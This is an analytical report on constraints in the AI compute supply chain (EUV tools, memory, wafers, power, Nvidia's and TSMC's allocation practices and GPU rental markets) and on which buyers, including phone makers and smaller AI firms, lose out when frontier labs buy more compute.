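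EUV tools therefore don't limit AI compute today. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel forecasts 30 gigawatts of new compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. Even if all the 2026 chips needed as many EUV passes as Rubin, they would occupy about 105 tools, well under half of those in use. Once there are enough buildings to house the tools, the supply of new tools limits how fast production can grow. Seventy new tools raise annual production by at most 20 gigawatts, about the yearly increase in Patel's forecast.

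Patel expects this limit to start binding in 2028 or 2029 because the tools are hard to make. Each one contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers. He guesses that Zeiss's specialized workforce for this is under a thousand people. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it on several planes and reassembles it at the customer's factory, which takes many months.

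A few developments could ease the problem. ASML sells upgrades that make existing tools faster. Many are mainly software, and ASML's finance chief says in a company video interview (ASML, 2026) that customers get the improvement instantly. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by around the end of the decade, which would produce many more bits per pass. Patel thinks China will have working EUV tools by 2030 but won't yet be able to make many.

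### How long can a shortage last?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *TPU competition, why we should sell chips to China* that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years. He says suppliers only need to see the demand, and "once you can build ten, you can build a million." If TSMC believes in the demand, he says, it will convince ASML. His best example is packaging, which people stopped talking about after the industry had worked on it for two years. He also says chips are improving so quickly that the same number of wafers provides far more compute than it used to.

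Dylan Patel agrees that suppliers respond to demand but thinks news of that demand takes much longer to reach them. A lab knows how much compute it wants, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each company further up the chain plans for less again. By his account, people who followed AI closely could see in 2024 that newer models would need much more memory. Prices took about a year to rise, manufacturers took another three to six months to start building factories, and the factories take two years to build. The new supply therefore arrives more than three years after the need was foreseeable, but at most two and a half years after prices rose. Both men could be right about this case, because Huang starts counting when the supplier is convinced.

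The disagreement is about whether anyone will persuade the suppliers of EUV parts to expand in time. In the later interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion of factory investment is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that over five years those chips could bring in more than a trillion dollars of revenue. He argued that with so much money at stake, somebody would surely pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel conceded that giving Zeiss $10 billion would change things, if someone did the same for every other company in the chain. But he doesn't expect that to happen in the next few years, partly because the labs don't yet earn enough to fund the expansion themselves. His forecast of about 100 tools in 2030 therefore depends more on how he expects companies to behave than on a physical limit.

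ASML's plans have since moved closer to Huang's view. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it would make around 65 standard EUV tools that year, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 105 to 110 in 2028, so ASML would pass Patel's figure two years early. It didn't need new clean rooms for this expansion, according to the summary in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of an ASML investor call. By October it was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports, and had begun building a second campus.

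However, ASML also said in October that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. A shortage that lasted through 2028 would still fit Huang's forecast of two to three years, so the two forecasts differ only for 2029 and 2030.

Faster growth at ASML would also take a long time to raise the limit on annual production much. If its output kept growing 30% a year, it would make about 185 tools in 2030 instead of 100. But most of the extra tools would have arrived only recently, so the number in use at the end of that year would be about 860 instead of 700. Annual production could then reach about 245 gigawatts instead of 200, an increase of less than a quarter.

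Both men have a financial interest in what people believe about this. Nvidia benefits when suppliers expand, because it gets more parts at lower prices while the suppliers bear much of the risk of overbuilding. Huang says he spends a lot of his time persuading them how large the industry will become. SemiAnalysis sells data about factories, chips and data centers, and that data is worth more to its customers when those things are scarce. ASML's order book is better evidence than either man's forecast.

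### Power and sites

Huang and Dylan Patel also disagree about power, but here Huang is more worried. He told Dwarkesh Patel that adding chip capacity is a two- or three-year problem, while expanding the energy supply takes a long time and can be blocked by bad policy. He called plumbers and electricians the hardest bottleneck. Dylan Patel thinks power is a difficult but solvable problem because its supply chains are much simpler than those for chips.

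Power and buildings do limit some compute in the short run. Patel said in March 2026 that several cloud companies were delivering less than they had promised because their data centers were late. A data center can go up in less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months, but getting electricity to it often takes longer. A developer who wants to use the grid needs permits and a place in the interconnection queue, the grid operator's waiting list for new connections.

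The alternative is to generate power on site, usually from gas. Only three companies, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens, make the most efficient large turbines. Patel's firm estimated they could together produce about 60 gigawatts a year, only some of it for AI. Google was already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and Elon Musk has said the wait for the blades of one turbine runs past 2030.

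Patel says data centers can use worse power sources instead, such as converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centers. It expects on-site generation to supply about half of new capacity by the end of the decade.

These options cost more, but power is a small part of the cost of a data center. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives cost up to $3,500. The difference is at most $2 billion per gigawatt, which adds about 4% to the cost of building the data center. A lab that can get chips will readily pay that.

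The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because its operators size it for a few hours of peak demand. Patel thinks enough batteries and backup plants could free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he admits the regulation would be hard. These are his own firm's estimates, and the total depends on many separate things going well.

Workers may be harder to find than generators. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees with Huang that labor is a major constraint, but he expects builders to reduce the need for it by assembling large sections of data centers in Asian factories.

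When one lab leases a powered site, other labs can't use that site. If only a few sites can come online in the next twelve months, the labs are competing for a nearly fixed supply, and a lab that reserves land and turbines early can make its rivals wait.

But losing a site takes compute from a rival only if the rival has chips and nowhere else to put them. When chips are scarcer than sites, the rival mostly just has to find another site. Google seemed to be in this position in early 2026, when, according to Patel, it was filling data centers with Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs. Given about three years, developers can also build new sites wherever there is land and a gas pipeline, unless Huang is right about energy policy. It is therefore plausible that one lab could delay another by months by taking sites, but much less plausible that it could limit its rival for years.

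### What this implies for supply elasticity

The inputs can be combined with the formula from the previous section, in which 1/s is the sum of each input's share of the cost divided by its own elasticity. Patel says that memory takes about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. Suppose its elasticity within a year is 0.2, that N3 wafers make up 2% of the cost with an elasticity of 0.1, and that everything else has an elasticity of 2. Then

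1/s = 0.30 / 0.2 + 0.02 / 0.1 + 0.68 / 2 = 2.04

The supply elasticity is about 0.5. With the demand elasticity of 0.82 from the earlier example, other buyers would buy less, by an amount equal to about 63% of a new lab's order. This assumes that TSMC lets its price rise until supply matches demand. If TSMC holds the price down and rations wafers, that share is close to 100% within a year.

Nobody has published elasticities for these inputs, so the ratings in the table are judgments based on the lead times. "Low" means an elasticity below about 0.3, "moderate" 0.3 to 1, and "high" above 1.

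| Input | Time to add capacity | Within one year | After three years | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Up to two or three years; contractors can help sooner | Moderate | High | High |
| High-bandwidth memory | About two years for a new factory | Low | Moderate | High, unless EUV tools run short |
| N3 and newer logic wafers | Two to three years for a new factory | Low in total; moderate for AI, which can outbid phone makers | Moderate | High, unless EUV tools run short |
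| EUV tools | Orders for 2027 nearly full by July 2026 | Low, mainly from upgrades | Moderate | Moderate if Patel is right, high if Huang is |
| Power and sites | Under a year for the building, often longer for the electricity | Low | High if Patel is right, moderate if Huang is | High |

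## How do suppliers decide who gets scarce chips?

A supplier that holds its price down during a shortage has to choose among customers by something other than price. TSMC and Nvidia mostly favor customers that commit early, while memory makers and companies that rent out compute rely more on price. Who loses out when a new lab places an order therefore depends on which of these suppliers is short of supply.

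### Nvidia's queue

Jensen Huang explained how Nvidia allocates scarce chips to Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, when he was still chief executive. He had resigned before the November earnings call that Wheatley (2026) describes in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

Nvidia forecasts demand with its customers because chips and data centers both take a long time to build, but a customer gets a place in the queue only after sending a purchase order. Nvidia fills orders in the order it receives them, though it may skip a customer whose data center isn't ready. Huang says Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and never raises a price it has quoted, even if demand soars, because he wants customers to be able to depend on it. He also denied a story that Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the three did have dinner, but that Musk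 and Ellison only had to place an order.

If Nvidia works this way, a new lab's order delays only the customers who order later, and a rich rival among them can't pay for earlier delivery. Under the exception for unfinished data centers, a new lab with a finished building can receive chips before a rival that ordered first but is still building. That rival couldn't have used the chips yet, so it loses little unless Nvidia keeps it waiting after its building is finished.

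### Does Nvidia favor some customers?

Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. The supposed motive, which he had described in an earlier interview with Dylan Patel, is to keep any single company from holding most of the compute, which gives Nvidia more bargaining power over all of them. This is plausible because five hyperscalers provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and two of them, Google and Amazon, design competing chips.

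Huang rejected the idea, but in the same interview he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius, two other neoclouds, would not be where they are today. Dwarkesh Patel asked him how both things could be true. Huang answered that these companies had come to Nvidia with a business plan and asked for help, and that Nvidia invests when a company needs money to get started. Nvidia has reportedly invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and given it a financial backstop of up to $6.3 billion.

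His two statements are compatible. Nvidia can fill orders in strict sequence and still influence who places them, because its money lets a neocloud order chips it couldn't otherwise afford.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz doesn't believe that Nvidia fills orders in a strict sequence. He says demand at Nvidia's prices was many times supply for a long time, so a customer's survival could depend on its allocation. He argues that a company that didn't care which customers it served would have raised its prices, and that a pure queue would have distributed the chips differently. He thinks Nvidia picks winners through the size of its allocations and investments, while keeping its customers in competition with each other. He has no inside information, and he owns Nvidia shares.

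Mowshowitz's argument about price is weaker than it looks. Low prices are consistent with Nvidia filling orders first come, first served, and a company that expects to sell to the same customers for decades may not want to raise prices on them in a shortage. The distribution of chips would be better evidence, but he doesn't say how a queue would have distributed them, and nobody outside Nvidia can compare order dates with delivery dates.

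Huang's own earlier remarks give him some support. On an earnings call in February 2024, Huang said "We allocate fairly" and that the big cloud companies knew in advance what quantities and allocation to expect (Robison 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). That sounds more like planned allocation than a queue. He also said that Nvidia tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily", which may be an early version of the rule about unfinished data centers.

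If Nvidia does spread its chips across more buyers, startup labs and small cloud companies get them before their turn, and the biggest buyers wait longer. This wouldn't necessarily take compute from frontier labs, because neoclouds rent much of their capacity to those labs. OpenAI rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave, so if Nvidia favored CoreWeave over Microsoft, OpenAI might simply rent more from CoreWeave and less from Microsoft.

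Even the suspicion of favoritism can distort orders. Robison points out that customers who distrust the process may order more than they need. The shortage then looks worse than it is, and some of those customers eventually have spare machines.

### How Nvidia got most of TSMC's wafers

In 2025 Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's N3 wafers, according to Dylan Patel. Apple has since been moving its phone processors to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process, which for now can make only mobile chips. That left N3 wafers for other customers, and Nvidia had asked for them first, signing orders it could not cancel or return, possibly with deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. Both companies had run into problems, including delays to their own chips. TSMC also checked with circuit board and memory makers that there would be enough of those parts for the wafers Nvidia wanted.

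TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) also reports that Nvidia secured wafers, packaging, memory, circuit boards and specialized glass early, while Google secured critical components late and ran short. Latecomers can't easily switch manufacturers, because companies finalize most chip designs one to three years ahead, and Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nanometers.

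Dwarkesh Patel cites SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will use 86% of N3 capacity in 2027 and that Nvidia alone will have around 70%. If both are right, the other AI chip designers will share about 16%.

TSMC considers the type of chip as well as who ordered first. Dylan Patel says it is more willing to supply wafers for ordinary server processors than for accelerators, because it expects server processor sales to grow more slowly but more steadily. Amazon therefore finds it easier to get wafers for its Graviton processor than for its Trainium accelerator, and AMD finds it easier to get them for its processors than for its GPUs. This affects the displaced share, because if TSMC protects server processors, the wafers for an extra accelerator have to come from phones and PCs or from another accelerator. A rival can be hurt only if they come from another accelerator.

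Huang says Nvidia and TSMC have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract, and that "rough justice" evens out the good and bad deals. He presumably means they have no long-term agreement covering everything, since Nvidia does make binding purchases. Its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion by November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

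A late customer can still get more capacity. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocations as orders changed. Nvidia and Apple still dominated, but Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, had obtained more N3 capacity after sending TSMC more finished designs. N3 was still in short supply, so some of that capacity would probably have gone to another customer otherwise.

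A new lab normally buys or rents accelerators from a designer that already has an allotment at TSMC, rather than ordering wafers itself. In the short run, its purchases therefore leave fewer chips for that designer's other customers. Nvidia's customers include most frontier labs but also thousands of other companies. TPUs have far fewer users, and Google's own lab is one of the largest. Huang, who was selling a competing product, said that Anthropic accounted for all of the growth in TPUs. Buying a gigawatt of TPUs is therefore more likely to directly reduce a rival's supply than buying a gigawatt of Nvidia chips, and Anthropic's large TPU order in 2025 is the obvious case to examine.

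### Memory makers raise their prices

Memory makers have raised prices during the shortage, which Huang says Nvidia won't do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory in early 2026 at roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. Dylan Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. Memory makers were also signing long agreements with their biggest customers, and in March 2026 Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals.

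The high prices pushed out buyers with thin margins. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by much more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned planned clusters that would no longer earn enough. SemiAnalysis treats these clusters as supply that never reached the market. But if Nvidia had other customers waiting, most of those accelerators presumably went to someone else. If so, the higher prices mainly shifted chips to the buyers best able to pay, including frontier labs.

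### Rented compute goes to whoever will pay

The market for rented compute comes closest to an auction, although part of it still rations compute by making customers wait. SemiAnalysis divides this market by contract length.

For rentals of less than three months, providers usually post a fixed price and seldom change it. When every machine is taken, a new customer can't get one. This happened with all types of GPU in early 2026, and customers who had machines kept them even after prices rose.

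Suppliers negotiate contracts of three months to about three years individually, and the prices of these contracts respond faster. SemiAnalysis' index for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Frontier labs dominate four- and five-year contracts. One deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators.

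When one of the shorter contracts expires, the chips go to the customer willing to pay the most. Dylan Patel says the labs that agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s costing about $1.40 were signing for another two or three years on chips already about two years old.

An old chip can become more expensive when customers can't get enough new ones. Patel says that if anyone could buy as many new chips as they liked, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would be worth about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But the newer chips are sold out, so a customer's alternative to the H100 is no chip at all, and the price it will pay depends on how much money a current model can earn on that chip. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 could produce more output, and each piece was worth more.

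Frontier labs usually do well in this contest. SemiAnalysis says they have been renting on shorter contracts to supplement their big clusters, and renewing their old H100 contracts so that the chips never return to the market. Smaller AI companies have tried to protect themselves by signing for more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. The data company Silicon Data found that some businesses were paying more than the current rate to lock in capacity for later, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half were completely sold out. (SemiAnalysis arranges some of these deals, so it benefits when customers feel that they have to hurry.)

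A new lab that rents in this market mostly takes compute from tenants with expiring contracts and little money. A rival with a five-year contract keeps its machines at the old price. Over 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts longer than three years, so only a small part of it can go to a different tenant in any one year.

A rival can also use older chips to shift some of its lost compute onto smaller companies. If a new lab's order delays the rival's next cluster by a month, the rival can spend more to outbid smaller companies for H100s in the meantime, leaving them with less compute. This can cover a short delay but not a missing gigawatt, because too little of the market is on short contracts. It also works better for some uses than for others. SemiAnalysis says H100s can still be the best value for training, whereas the largest models run best on systems like the GB300.

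### Rental prices at the end of 2026

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these hourly prices for late November:

| Accelerator | Price per hour | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

These are "implied" prices from an index that EconoTimes doesn't name, so the H100 figure isn't directly comparable with the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts in March. But rents seem to have risen over the year as a whole. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that they went up while the price of using AI models fell.

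The shortage also showed signs of easing in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had appeared within weeks. In the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers say that some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also expects new US limits on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia to free some capacity for American labs, at least for a while.

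These reports don't necessarily conflict, because rents can be higher than in the spring and still be falling from a peak. A few weeks of falling rents don't show that the shortage of wafers and memory is over. But if the surplus lasts, labs that rent existing machines could take almost no compute from rivals, however scarce new chips are.

### Buying through a cloud company

A lab can lease chips that a cloud company has already ordered instead of joining Nvidia's queue itself. This doesn't lengthen anyone else's wait, because Nvidia delivers the same chips to the same customer. The lease takes compute from whoever would otherwise have used the chips, which could be another lab, a group of smaller tenants or the cloud company itself. Dylan Patel says some cloud companies had set aside capacity for internal projects unrelated to frontier AI and might now sell it instead, in which case no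 rival would lose compute.

Suppose a cloud company will receive a gigawatt of chips next spring (the numbers here are invented). Without a new lab's order, it would rent 0.3 gigawatts to a rival lab and 0.5 to smaller customers, and use 0.2 itself. If the new lab leases the whole gigawatt, the rival will be 0.3 gigawatts short from that spring. If the new lab instead joins the back of the queue and receives its chips a year later, the rival will get its compute on time, and only buyers who order after the new lab will lose out.

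The cloud company may then order another gigawatt to replace the first. When it arrives, the rival and the other tenants can get their compute a year late, so the new lab has in effect swapped places with them in the queue. Customers who order after the cloud company's replacement order also wait longer, just as they would have if the lab had placed its own order.

A young lab can also benefit from a cloud company's credit. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the compute to an AI lab. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its customer is one of the safest companies in the world, and the lab gets a cluster it might not have secured by itself. Where suppliers favor buyers who can make large, early commitments, this arrangement can move a new lab ahead of better-established companies with less credit.

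Some of the compute behind a lab's products isn't covered by its leases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, run the models on their own machines and share the revenue with Anthropic. Patel included this compute when he estimated in March that Anthropic could reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Counting only the chips a lab has ordered or leased therefore underestimates how much compute its customers use, and may miss some of the buyers who couldn't get chips.

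## Who goes without when frontier labs buy more?

A new lab's purchase hurts a rival only if the rival ends up buying less as a result. In 2026, most buyers of advanced chips and memory were not frontier labs. They included advertising businesses, small AI companies and makers of cheap phones. When one frontier lab buys more, these buyers absorb some of the shortfall, which reduces the effect on other frontier labs.

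### How much compute do frontier labs use?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five frontier labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20%.

The world total depends on how long new chips take to install. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

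The evidence on the labs varies a lot in quality. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's published power capacity into chips using the mix that Nvidia sold each year, and OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer. The main source for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That estimate fits poorly with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. The xAI figure comes mostly from its two big data centers in Memphis.

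Google and Meta require the most guesswork, because neither company publishes how much compute its frontier lab gets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, since businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and 57% of the other half:

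0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

For Meta the guess is also about half, but anything from 33% to 80% is plausible, and Epoch admits that this is "pretty rough".

Epoch's newer medians for the five labs, from September, add up to 38% of the 16 million. A six-month delay reduces both the world total and the number of chips that Google and Meta had running, which brings the labs' share to about 47%. Adding the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models could bring it to roughly half. "Less than half" is therefore probably right, but the margin is small enough that it could be wrong.

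### What the rest of the compute does

Google and Meta use many of their chips for recommender systems, which choose the ads, posts and videos that people see. By Epoch's median estimates, recommenders and other in-house uses outside frontier AI took up about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the two companies, or a tenth of the world total. Google Cloud had about 1.1 million more that weren't running Google's own models, but some of those were TPUs that it rents to Anthropic, which is also a frontier lab.

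That leaves about 7 million H100-equivalents, nearly half the world's compute, and nobody has published a breakdown of it. Epoch AI thinks the likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and people building AI for images, biology or robots. It also says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier efforts, so some of this compute may belong to rivals.

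Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some of their labs train models close to the frontier, and someone worried about competition with China might count them as rivals. Including them wouldn't change the totals much. Patel puts the leading Chinese labs at 100 to 200 megawatts at most, except for ByteDance, which has considerably more.

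Frontier labs may not be able to outbid everybody on this list easily. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise in the time they spend on Instagram videos. Epoch thinks the gains from scaling up these systems could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so Meta would want a very high price to give up those chips.

Small AI companies are easier to price out of compute. Patel says that at rents of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, almost anyone can make money by renting a rack, downloading an open-weight model and selling access to it. Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If the rent rises to $25 million, many of the companies selling open-weight models have to stop, while Anthropic still makes a profit.

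The outcome of competition for compute depends on how much each buyer earns per megawatt, and some frontier labs earn much less than others. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has rented compute to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, presumably because it expected to earn less by using the machines itself. So a frontier lab with weak sales may give up compute before Meta's advertising business does.

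### The average buyer and the marginal buyer

Epoch's shares are averages over all the compute in use. A new order takes chips from marginal buyers, those who were only just willing to pay the old price or were last in the queue. These buyers may be very different from the average buyer.

Rivals' share of the world's compute doesn't determine how much they lose when a new lab buys chips. Suppose rivals use 40% of it. If every marginal buyer is a startup selling access to open-weight models, the new lab takes nothing from rivals. If the marginal buyer is SpaceX, deciding whether to rent out a new data center or train its own model there, all the compute the new lab gains comes from a rival.

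If Google receives fewer TPUs than it wanted, its managers decide whether DeepMind, the ad business or a cloud customer gets fewer, and outsiders don't see that decision. To identify the marginal buyers, someone would need to know which orders suppliers refused or delayed, and suppliers don't publish that.

The market for phones has much better data, and the losses there have been very uneven.

### Wafers that would have gone into phones

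Chiam and colleagues expected AI's share of N3 output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would leave almost nothing for phone and PC chips.

TSMC has reasons to favor AI customers. Their chips are larger and harder to package, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI has driven most of TSMC's recent growth while phone sales have been flat, and the big labs' commitments let TSMC see demand several years ahead. A phone maker that can't get enough N3 wafers can keep selling last year's processor or move early to N2, the 2-nanometer process that comes next. Some phone makers were going to move to N2 anyway, so AI buyers didn't cause the whole shift.

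Chiam and colleagues call smartphones a possible "release valve" for the shortage and calculate how much supply they could free up. Phone makers were due to get 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026.

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

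At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, moving 5% of the phone wafers to Rubin would supply about 0.4 gigawatts, and moving 25% would supply about 2 gigawatts. A new lab that wanted one gigawatt could in principle get all its processors from a 13% cut in phone wafers, without taking any from a rival. But the industry is adding about 30 gigawatts in 2026, so even the larger transfer would increase that by only 7%. The lab would also need memory to use the processors.

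### Memory that would have gone into phones

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, partly because each HBM chip needs room for thousands of vertical connections to the chips above and below it. The rest of the difference comes from stacking. Manufacturers thin the chips and bond eight or twelve of them together, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack, whereas a maker of ordinary memory loses only the bad chips. If each layer in a twelve-chip stack had a hypothetical 98% chance of working, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

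HBM therefore takes far more wafers from other memory users than its share of bits suggests. Based on Chiam and colleagues' figures for 2026, HBM accounts for about 9% of world demand for memory bits. Because it needs three times as many wafers per bit as other memory, it uses about 22% of the wafers.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much memory one gigawatt of accelerators takes from other buyers. A gigawatt runs about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, which have 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or 1.1 billion gigabits in total. The wafers used to make that HBM could have produced 3.3 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 11 billion gigabits. One gigawatt of accelerators thus uses about as much memory capacity as 3% of the world's consumer device shipments.

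Each new gigawatt doesn't necessarily remove 3% of phones and PCs from the shops. Memory makers also expand, and as long as they earn as much from ordinary memory as from HBM, an extra order for HBM mostly takes HBM from other AI chips. But AI servers also need ordinary memory, for which they compete directly with phones. Nvidia's new Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

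Phone and PC buyers are already paying higher prices because of AI demand. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of memory and flash storage capacity. The table gives IDC's December 2026 forecasts, as reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

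| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | about 180 million |
| Average phone price | – | +28.7% | +16.5%, to $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |
| Average PC price | – | – | +15.7% |

IDC expects memory supply to improve only in the second half of 2028. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger drop in phone shipments for 2026 than IDC now expects, but IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. Shipments are clearly falling, though. In the third quarter of 2026 they were 22% lower than a year earlier, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

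Almost all of the loss falls on people who buy cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by about 350 million between 2025 and 2027. That is more than the fall in the whole market, because shipments of more expensive phones rise slightly, partly because some models that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. The average price also rises as cheap models disappear, so the price of any particular phone has probably risen by less than the table suggests. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where most phones sell for more than $800.

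Cheap PCs are disappearing too. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools.

Market share can be a poor predictor of which buyers go without, as the split between Apple and Android shows. Apple will ship about 23% of all phones in 2026, but IDC expects it to account for only 5% of the decline in 2027. Android phones account for about 90%. Allocating the decline by market share would make Apple's part more than four times too large. The richest frontier labs may be in a similar position among buyers of AI compute, because they have plenty of money and customers who will pay more. If so, a new lab's rivals bear a share of the loss well below their share of purchases, as long as there are weaker buyers to push out.

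### How fast the buffer shrinks

The fewer wafers phone makers have left, the harder it is for AI companies to get more by outbidding them. If AI companies use 60% of N3 output and want 10% more wafers, they need another 6% of the total, and everyone else has to give up 15% of their wafers. Once AI companies use 86%, the same 10% increase would take 61% of everyone else's wafers. After that, an AI chip designer can get more N3 wafers only from another AI chip designer or from new capacity.

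The move to N2 may restore some of this buffer by letting AI companies take wafers from phone makers again for a while. Phone makers are the first big customers for N2, and AI chips will follow them there, as they did on N3. AMD plans to make part of its MI400 accelerator on N2.

The buffer within AI compute is shrinking as well. In August 2026 Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% of what is added in 2027. By 2028 their share could reach 70–80% if their recent growth continued, though he was much less sure of that. Combining these shares with his forecast of total additions gives:

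| Year | Added worldwide | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 9 GW | 21 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 20–25 GW | 25–30 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 49–56 GW | 14–21 GW |

In 2027 the other buyers would still get more new compute than in 2026, but the two labs' purchases would slow that growth. In 2028 the other buyers would get less than in 2027, and perhaps less than in 2026. These buyers include the frontier labs at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

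Patel has several doubts about 2028. He thinks the two labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get that much, and Google, Meta or Amazon might refuse to sell. Regulators might also stop the labs from releasing their best models, or the labs might hold them back for safety reasons. In either case, the labs' revenue per megawatt would grow more slowly, making it harder for them to outbid everyone else.

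Epoch AI reaches a similar picture with simpler arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and multiply it by four every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

The share that matters for a new order is the labs' share of new compute, which is higher than their share of the total. If the world goes from 100 units to 300 in a year and the two labs go from 20 to 80, the labs take 60 of the 200 units added, or 30%. That happens to match Patel's estimate for 2026. At these growth rates, the labs' share of the year's additions is always 1.5 times their share of the total at the start of the year.

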